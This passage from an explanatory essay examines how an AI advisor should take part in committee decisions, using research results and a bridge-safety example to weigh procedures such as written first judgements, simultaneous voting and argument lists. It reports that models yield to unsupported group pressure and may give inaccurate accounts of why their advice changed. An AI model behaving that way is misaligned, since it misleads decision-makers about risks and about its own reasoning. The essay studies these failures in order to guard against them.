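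Even the successes may not carry over to a committee. In these tests the bare suggestion was always wrong and the reference note always supported the right answer, so a model could improve both scores by learning to trust anything that looked like a reference note. That habit could mislead it in a meeting, where an impressive document may be wrong or a brief objection right. The models already relied partly on presentation. When the same note began with "I think", as if it were the user's own claim, the average share of mistakes they corrected fell by 7 to 15 percentage points, depending on the model.

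Ma and colleagues also tried adjusting the models' internal signals directly. The signals for yielding and for using evidence pointed in similar directions, so the team removed their shared part before adjusting each one. With this change, 10 of 36 settings improved the use of evidence without increasing yielding, up from 5. The gains were small and varied between models.

### Is the frontier a fact about models or about methods?

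Some trade-off is unavoidable when a right group and a wrong group use the same words. In the frontier experiment, the message "we all think the answer is B" gave a model no clue about whether the group was right, so the model could judge only from its own knowledge of the question. An instruction to stand firm doesn't add to that knowledge, so it can only make the model give way less often to both kinds of group. A better-informed human advisor would be right more often but would face the same trade-off.

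The frontier therefore depends on the information available, so new information can move it. In mathematics, deriving the answer supplied that information. A document can also supply it, which may be why telling models to revise only if an excerpt supported the change worked fairly well in Tang and Lin's test, where specialists disagreed without giving reasons.

The trade-off that Shapira and colleagues found is not logically necessary. The text showed whether a claim came from a user with no evidence or from a textbook, so a model could have resisted the first and accepted the second. The instructions mentioned only users, but the models also became less receptive to textbooks. The trade-off is therefore a fault in how these models respond to these methods, and the partial success of joint training suggests that developers can reduce it. But no method in these studies reliably improved both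 measures across models and types of question.

### How firm should an accurate advisor be?

When members disagree without giving reasons, how firm an advisor should be depends on its accuracy. Suppose two advisors both recommend keeping the bridge open. A mediocre one puts the chance of a defect at 0.30, and a highly accurate one puts it at 0.05. Both are well calibrated, so in cases like this the first is wrong about the bridge 30% of the time and the second 5%.

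Several members then call the bridge defective without explaining why. Each is right 80% of the time, whether a bridge is sound or defective, and their errors are independent. Each statement therefore has a likelihood ratio of 4 (0.80/0.20).

| Members who call the bridge defective | Mediocre advisor's credence in a defect | Accurate advisor's credence in a defect |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.05 |
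| One | 0.63 | 0.17 |
| Two | 0.87 | 0.46 |
| Three | 0.96 | 0.77 |

With a decision threshold of 0.40, the mediocre advisor should recommend closing the bridge after one member disagrees. The accurate advisor should do so only after a second member disagrees without repeating the first. Both treat each statement as equally strong evidence, but the accurate one starts further from the threshold. A more accurate model has a higher break-even ratio for the same reason.

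Some of the pattern across models may therefore be desirable. Among the 23 open models, the more accurate ones kept more of their right answers on the general exam (a correlation of 0.67) and accepted fewer corrections (−0.42). Opus 5 may have changed its answer less often than Sonnet 5 because it was more confident in its first answers. Opus 5 had no information that the researchers had chosen half of the questions because it got them wrong.

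High accuracy doesn't justify the same firmness against an argument the advisor can check, like the one about page 14 of the meeting papers. Suppose last year's inspection report lowered the accurate advisor's credence from 0.50 to 0.05. If a member shows that the report describes a different bridge, the advisor should return to 0.50 and recommend closing, even if everyone else still thinks the bridge is safe.

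## How should the advisor's part in a meeting be arranged?

No method yet makes a model reliably resist bad arguments while staying open to good ones. But a committee can choose what its advisor reads, when it has to answer and who sees the answer. Those choices can reduce the influence of order, rank and repetition without changing the model, though each takes time or gives up information.

### First judgements on paper

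Before anyone speaks, each member can write down an option, a rough probability that the bridge is defective, and any relevant evidence they have seen. The advisor does the same using only the meeting papers. The software then keeps the advisor's answer out of the transcript, because Batra and colleagues found that models give extra weight to text labelled as their own earlier opinion.

These notes preserve impressions that a cascade would hide, and they show later who changed their mind. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) needed such a baseline to measure how people respond to AI advice. Where participants had not recorded a decision first, it estimated the change from other people who got no advice. Its main finding is that combining independent human and AI judgements improves accuracy compared with giving people the AI's advice. This is a reason to withhold the advisor's first answer until the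 members have written theirs. De Jong, Jacobsen and van Berkel (2025), in *Confirmation Bias as a Cognitive Resource in LLM-Supported Deliberation*, also want people to form their own ideas first, since early AI suggestions may steer everyone towards the same framing. Their paper is a position paper with no experiment of its own.

Thinking alone before a discussion can make people's views more extreme. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) had 1,173 people discuss a disputed policy, such as police use of live facial recognition, in 391 groups of three. For seven minutes beforehand, some talked to a chatbot that asked about their reasons and the other side's without taking a position. Others answered similar questions alone in writing, and the rest watched an unrelated video. Those who wrote alone ended up with slightly more extreme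 views than those who watched the video, and their discussions were no better.

Groups with the chatbot scored 0.31 standard deviations higher on an index of discussion quality than the video groups, so about 62% of them scored above the median video group. The gain came from groups whose members disagreed at the start. However, the index measures how well people justify their views and respond to others, not whether they reach the right answer. The same model that powered the chatbot scored the discussions, although the researchers checked a sample by hand.

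About 14% of the chatbot's users moved between support, neutrality and opposition before the discussion began, compared with 6% of those who watched the video. A committee that uses such a chatbot should therefore collect members' first judgements before they talk to it, because afterwards five members' opinions may all have been shaped by the chatbot.

### Voting at the same moment

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks panels of outside experts for advice on new drugs and medical devices. Until 2007, panel members voted aloud one after another and gave their reasons as they went. The FDA feared that early votes would influence later ones, so its *Voting Procedures for Advisory Committee Meetings* (2008) recommends that voting members vote at the same time. Before the vote, the chair draws out every member's views, including those of non-voting members. Afterwards, the panel puts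 each name and vote on the public record, and members may explain their votes.

*Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups* compares 563 meetings held between 1999 and 2016. A boxed warning is a prominent notice on a drug's label about serious risks.

| | Voting in turn | Voting at once |
|---|---|---|
| Votes that were unanimous | 45% | 26% |
| Questions that members addressed to a named colleague | 8.0% | 9.9% |
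| Drugs later withdrawn or discontinued | 6 of 70 | 5 of 145 |
| Drugs approved without a boxed warning that later got one | 14 of 43 | 6 of 68 |

After adjusting for differences between the meetings, unanimity fell less, from 45% to 32%. About half of that fall was associated with a wider range of topics in the discussion. Tian Heong Chan, one of the researchers, explains in Goizueta Business School's *Why Simultaneous Voting Makes for Good Decisions* that people who expect to hear everyone's reasons during the vote have less motive to ask for them beforehand.

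The evidence that decisions improved is weaker. Every panel switched at the same time, so there was no control group, and the FDA was also tightening its rules on conflicts of interest. Problems with drugs approved later also had less time to emerge. When the researchers adjusted for this shorter period, new boxed warnings still fell, but the fall in withdrawals could have been due to chance.

Simultaneous voting also doesn't undo the effects of speaking order. *Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior* examined split votes on the FDA's panel for heart and circulation devices. Members who spoke later were more likely to end up in the minority, even when everyone voted at the same time. In a simple cascade, late speakers would join the majority. Early speakers may instead have shaped the majority's view during the discussion.

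An AI advisor that announces its recommendation just before the vote is like an early voter. The committee could instead hold a trial vote and reveal the advisor's recommendation together with the results. The members would then discuss any differences and vote again.

### Delphi, and letting juniors speak first

The Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, goes further and removes the meeting. Experts answer a questionnaire privately. A coordinator sends everyone an anonymous summary of the answers, often with the reasons, and the experts revise their answers over several rounds. Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed the experiments in 1999 and found that Delphi groups were usually more accurate than ordinary discussion groups and than a simple average of separate estimates, but did not consistently beat other structured methods.

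An AI system could write the summaries quickly. But experts who see only the group's average may move towards it without learning anything, so the summaries need to include reasons. The method also prevents the engineer from asking the director a direct question and following up on an evasive answer.

Another old custom, in some military courts and councils, is for the most junior member to speak or vote first. Researchers have tested it less than Delphi. In 2001 the economists Marco Ottaviani and Peter Norman Sørensen showed in a theoretical model that this order isn't always best when experts care about appearing competent.

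A small calculation suggests how much it might help. Suppose four members each have a 65% chance of judging correctly whether the bridge has a defect, the works director has a 75% chance, and their errors are independent. They all initially think a defect is as likely as not, share only their verdicts, and reason perfectly from what they hear.

| Arrangement | Group is right |
|---|---|
| Director speaks first | 75% |
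| Director speaks last | 77% |
| Everyone writes a verdict first, and the group weighs them by reliability | 80% |

If the director speaks first, the others should all follow, so the group learns only the director's impression. If the director speaks last, two members who agree early can start a cascade that even the director should join. Written verdicts preserve all five impressions. The differences are modest, and they would disappear if people described what they saw instead of giving only verdicts. Rank is a poor guide to knowledge. Speaking first gives a junior engineer's sensor data more influence, but it gives the same advantage to a junior member with nothing to report.

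### A list of distinct arguments

A transcript gives the bus driver's story three times as much space as it deserves. The software can instead give the advisor a list with one row for each distinct argument:

| Argument | Basis | Source | Replies to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The sensor reading points to a defect | Sensor log | Engineer | – |
| 2. Damp weather triggers the same reading on 40% of sound bridges | Test records | Committee member | 1 |
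| 3. The bridge is safe | None given | Works director | – |
| 4. A driver once felt the deck sway | Second-hand, told three times | Committee member | – |

The source column preserves independent reports, which a strict count-once instruction discards along with the copies. If three members each spoke to a different driver, row 4 should record three sources.

The last column matters as much, because without it the advisor could take row 2 as a general remark about sensors and still give the engineer's reading its original weight. Its credence in a defect would then be 0.56 instead of 0.39, and it would recommend closing the bridge. A list also leaves out hesitations, concessions and avoided questions, so the advisor should be able to consult the transcript.

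Whoever keeps the list has some power over the outcome. Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) found this in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, where groups of three divided real donations among charities. In the larger of two studies, 225 groups talked for five minutes, some with an AI facilitator and some without. One version of the facilitator summarised the discussion, and another intervened when it detected problems such as premature agreement. Neither significantly increased agreement, perhaps because most groups already agreed closely. But the share given to one charity, the Global Fund for Women, was 3.8 percentage points lower with the summariser and 5.5 points lower with the other version.

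Based on the transcripts, the researchers suspect that the facilitators gave unusual proposals extra weight by restating them. They did not test this, and their analysis of effects on particular charities was only exploratory. Still, the bus driver's story could gain extra weight in the same way once it has its own row beside the sensor log. The basis column gives some protection, and each speaker should confirm or correct their own row, as users of OMOUAI do.

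### Judging the list without names

The software can hide the source column while the model assesses the arguments. This loses little information when the model can check an argument itself, and removing the names from the notes even improved decisions in Imel and colleagues' experiment.

Row 3, however, becomes nearly worthless without a name, because the director's unsupported claim is evidence only if the director is likely to know. The advisor can therefore read the list twice, first without names to assess what it can check, then with names and any track records to assess what depends on the speaker's word. If its view of the sensor log changes on the second reading, the engineer's title is probably influencing it. Even with the column hidden, technical vocabulary can reveal an expert.

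Hiding the names from the members is riskier. In *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) put 96 people into groups of three "seniors" and one "junior". The seniors could award the junior a bonus, and the junior's instructions favoured a riskier option than the seniors' did. In some discussions, GPT-4o posted arguments against the majority view. In others, the junior could also send private messages to GPT-4o, which reworded them and posted them as its own.

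| Juniors' average rating, from 1 to 7 | No AI | AI counterarguments | Counterarguments and relayed messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological safety (feeling safe to disagree) | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Overall experience of the process | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |

The relay was meant to protect the juniors, but they felt less safe with it. The seniors didn't know that a message might come from a colleague, and some said in interviews that they ignored the messages or gave them less weight because they came from an AI. The juniors saw their own views treated this way. Counterarguments alone made the juniors more satisfied, but about 80% of decisions across the experiment still matched the seniors' preference. Only about a dozen juniors tried each AI version, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain.

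The FDA rejects secret ballots for its panels so that the public can connect each expert opinion with the expert who holds it. A committee can still hide names during the model's first reading if it keeps them in the meeting and the minutes.

### Running the list in several orders

The software can give the model the finished list in several orders, although the meeting itself can be held only once. A reply has to stay with the argument it answers, so rows 1 and 2 form one block. That leaves three blocks, which can be arranged in six orders. Ten blocks would have more than 3.6 million orders, so the committee would use a sample of orders in which each block appears equally often in each position.

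Suppose the six orders give credences of 0.37, 0.38, 0.38, 0.39, 0.39 and 0.55. The average is 0.41, just above the 0.40 threshold for closing the bridge, although five of the six runs fall below it. Multiplying the odds would be wrong because every run uses the same evidence. The committee should learn that the choice is close and that one order gave a much higher credence than the others. Somebody should also repeat each order a few times, since the 0.55 may be due to random variation.

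Averaging across orders removes only the errors that depend on order, so a model that overrates the director in every order will still do so on average. Reordering can also lose information. If the director concedes, after hearing the engineer, that the sensor reading is genuine, that concession deserves more weight than a polite remark at the start. The original order should therefore be one of the runs, and the list should record what each speaker had already heard.

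The committee also has to decide how to show the results. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) gave people advice from panels of AIs. Small panels improved accuracy compared with a single AI, but larger ones didn't improve it further. When a panel agreed strongly, people relied on it too much. A single dissent reduced the pressure to go along with the panel, and wide disagreement confused people. Six runs of one model could easily look like six advisors who agree, so it is safer to report one credence with its range and explain that a single model produced all the runs.

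### Asking at set points

If the chair asks for a recommendation after every speech, the advisor's answers can drift even when no one has made a new argument, and each published answer may influence the next speaker. The bridge committee could ask three times: before the discussion, after the members have answered one another's arguments, and at the trial vote. Asking less often may also reduce order effects, as it seemed to do for Qiao and Lagnado's participants, but the committee should test this on its own advisor.

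It is better for the advisor to speak at set stages of the discussion than after a fixed number of turns. In the charity task, participants asked the summarising facilitator to interrupt less in 71 comments and to give more guidance in 39. The AI in Lee and colleagues' experiment spoke every eight turns, and one junior complained that this made it hard to raise a point at the right time.

The chair should ask the advisor the question in the same words each time, because rewording alone can change a model's answer. Similarly, the FDA recommends that committee members settle what a question means before they vote and not discuss it during the vote.

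Any member should still be able to call for an immediate recommendation when waiting for the next set point could be dangerous.

### What the advice does to the members

*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied teams that answered quiz questions with help from two AIs. Teams adopted correct AI advice 68% of the time on average, and 82% of the time when both AIs gave the same correct answer. When both gave the same wrong answer, teams abandoned their own correct answers in more than 10% of cases. When one AI agreed with a team's wrong answer, the team rejected the other AI's correct advice 64.5% of the time. Teams thus treated agreement as a sign that an answer was correct, which often helped them but misled them when the shared answer was wrong.

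An AI's influence also depends on who else is in the group. De Jong and colleagues cite research in which people conformed to a smaller majority when it included a language model. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026), people were less willing to adopt descriptions from partners they took to be AI, but this reluctance weakened when AI agents made up a large share of the group. A single AI advisor may therefore meet more resistance than several AI assistants giving the same advice.

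Members' satisfaction is a poor measure of whether the arrangement works. People in the charity task preferred to have a facilitator, and many said it made the discussion more inclusive. Yet speaking turns were no more evenly divided, and participants took slightly fewer of them (14 per discussion instead of 15). Parisi and colleagues also found that participants trusted the process more in the conditions where the facilitator shifted where the money went. A committee should check who spoke and what changed, as well as whether people liked the advisor. It could also count the new facts that came out, the measure on which the shared facilitator in Córdova and colleagues' hidden-profile experiment did best.

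### How to report a change

An advisor can lose trust by changing its advice or by never changing it. Kamijo, Kishishita and Shimokawa (2026), in *Damned if You Do, Damned if You Don’t*, tested this with a guessing game about a pot that was red or blue. The pot stayed the same throughout the game. In each round, an advisor drew balls that matched the pot's colour 60% of the time and recommended a colour, and a guesser then chose one. Some advisors wanted the guesser to be right, while others gained whenever the guesser chose a particular colour. The guesser didn't know which kind of advisor they had.

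In such a game, an honest advisor who drew one ball a round would recommend a different colour after three balls than after one 24% of the time, and 60% of those changes would correct a mistake. A guesser with no other information should always follow the advice, because it is more likely to be right than wrong even though some advisors are biased. People followed it only about 75% of the time. They followed it less after the advisor revised it or repeated the same colour for many rounds. Both effects were weaker when the advisor was automated, and people followed automated advice more often.

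These advisors could name only a colour. A committee's advisor can also give its reasons, which may help members tell a correction from a whim, although the experiment didn't test this. After the remark about damp weather, a useful notice would contain the following:

| Part of the notice | Bridge example |
|---|---|
| Old and new recommendation | "Close the bridge" has become "keep it open" |
| Argument responsible | Damp weather triggers this reading on 40% of sound bridges, not 20% |
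| Credence in a serious defect | 0.56 before, 0.39 now (closing is better above 0.40) |
| What would reverse the change | A false-alarm rate below about 38.6%, or a decision that a missed defect is more than 1.6 times as bad as an unnecessary closure |

The last row may be the most useful, because members can use it to decide what to look for next. Here it also shows how easily the new advice could change. The city would need readings from more than 2,000 sound bridges to distinguish a false-alarm rate of 38% from one of 40%, so it would do better to send someone to inspect the supports.

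The advisor should report its credence even when its recommendation stays the same, so that members can see whether it took new evidence into account or is just repeating itself.

A tidy notice can make a bad change more convincing. A model's account of its own reasons is unreliable, and it could attribute a change to the damp-weather remark when the director's title caused it. This is worse because people readily follow automated advice. The software should therefore copy the recommendations and credences from its records instead of having the model reproduce them from memory. Before the notice goes out, the software should also test the named argument by rerunning the list without that argument. If the advisor still switches to "keep it open" in most runs without the damp-weather remark, the notice should list the cause as unknown, and the chair should ask for more checks before the committee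 relies on the new advice.
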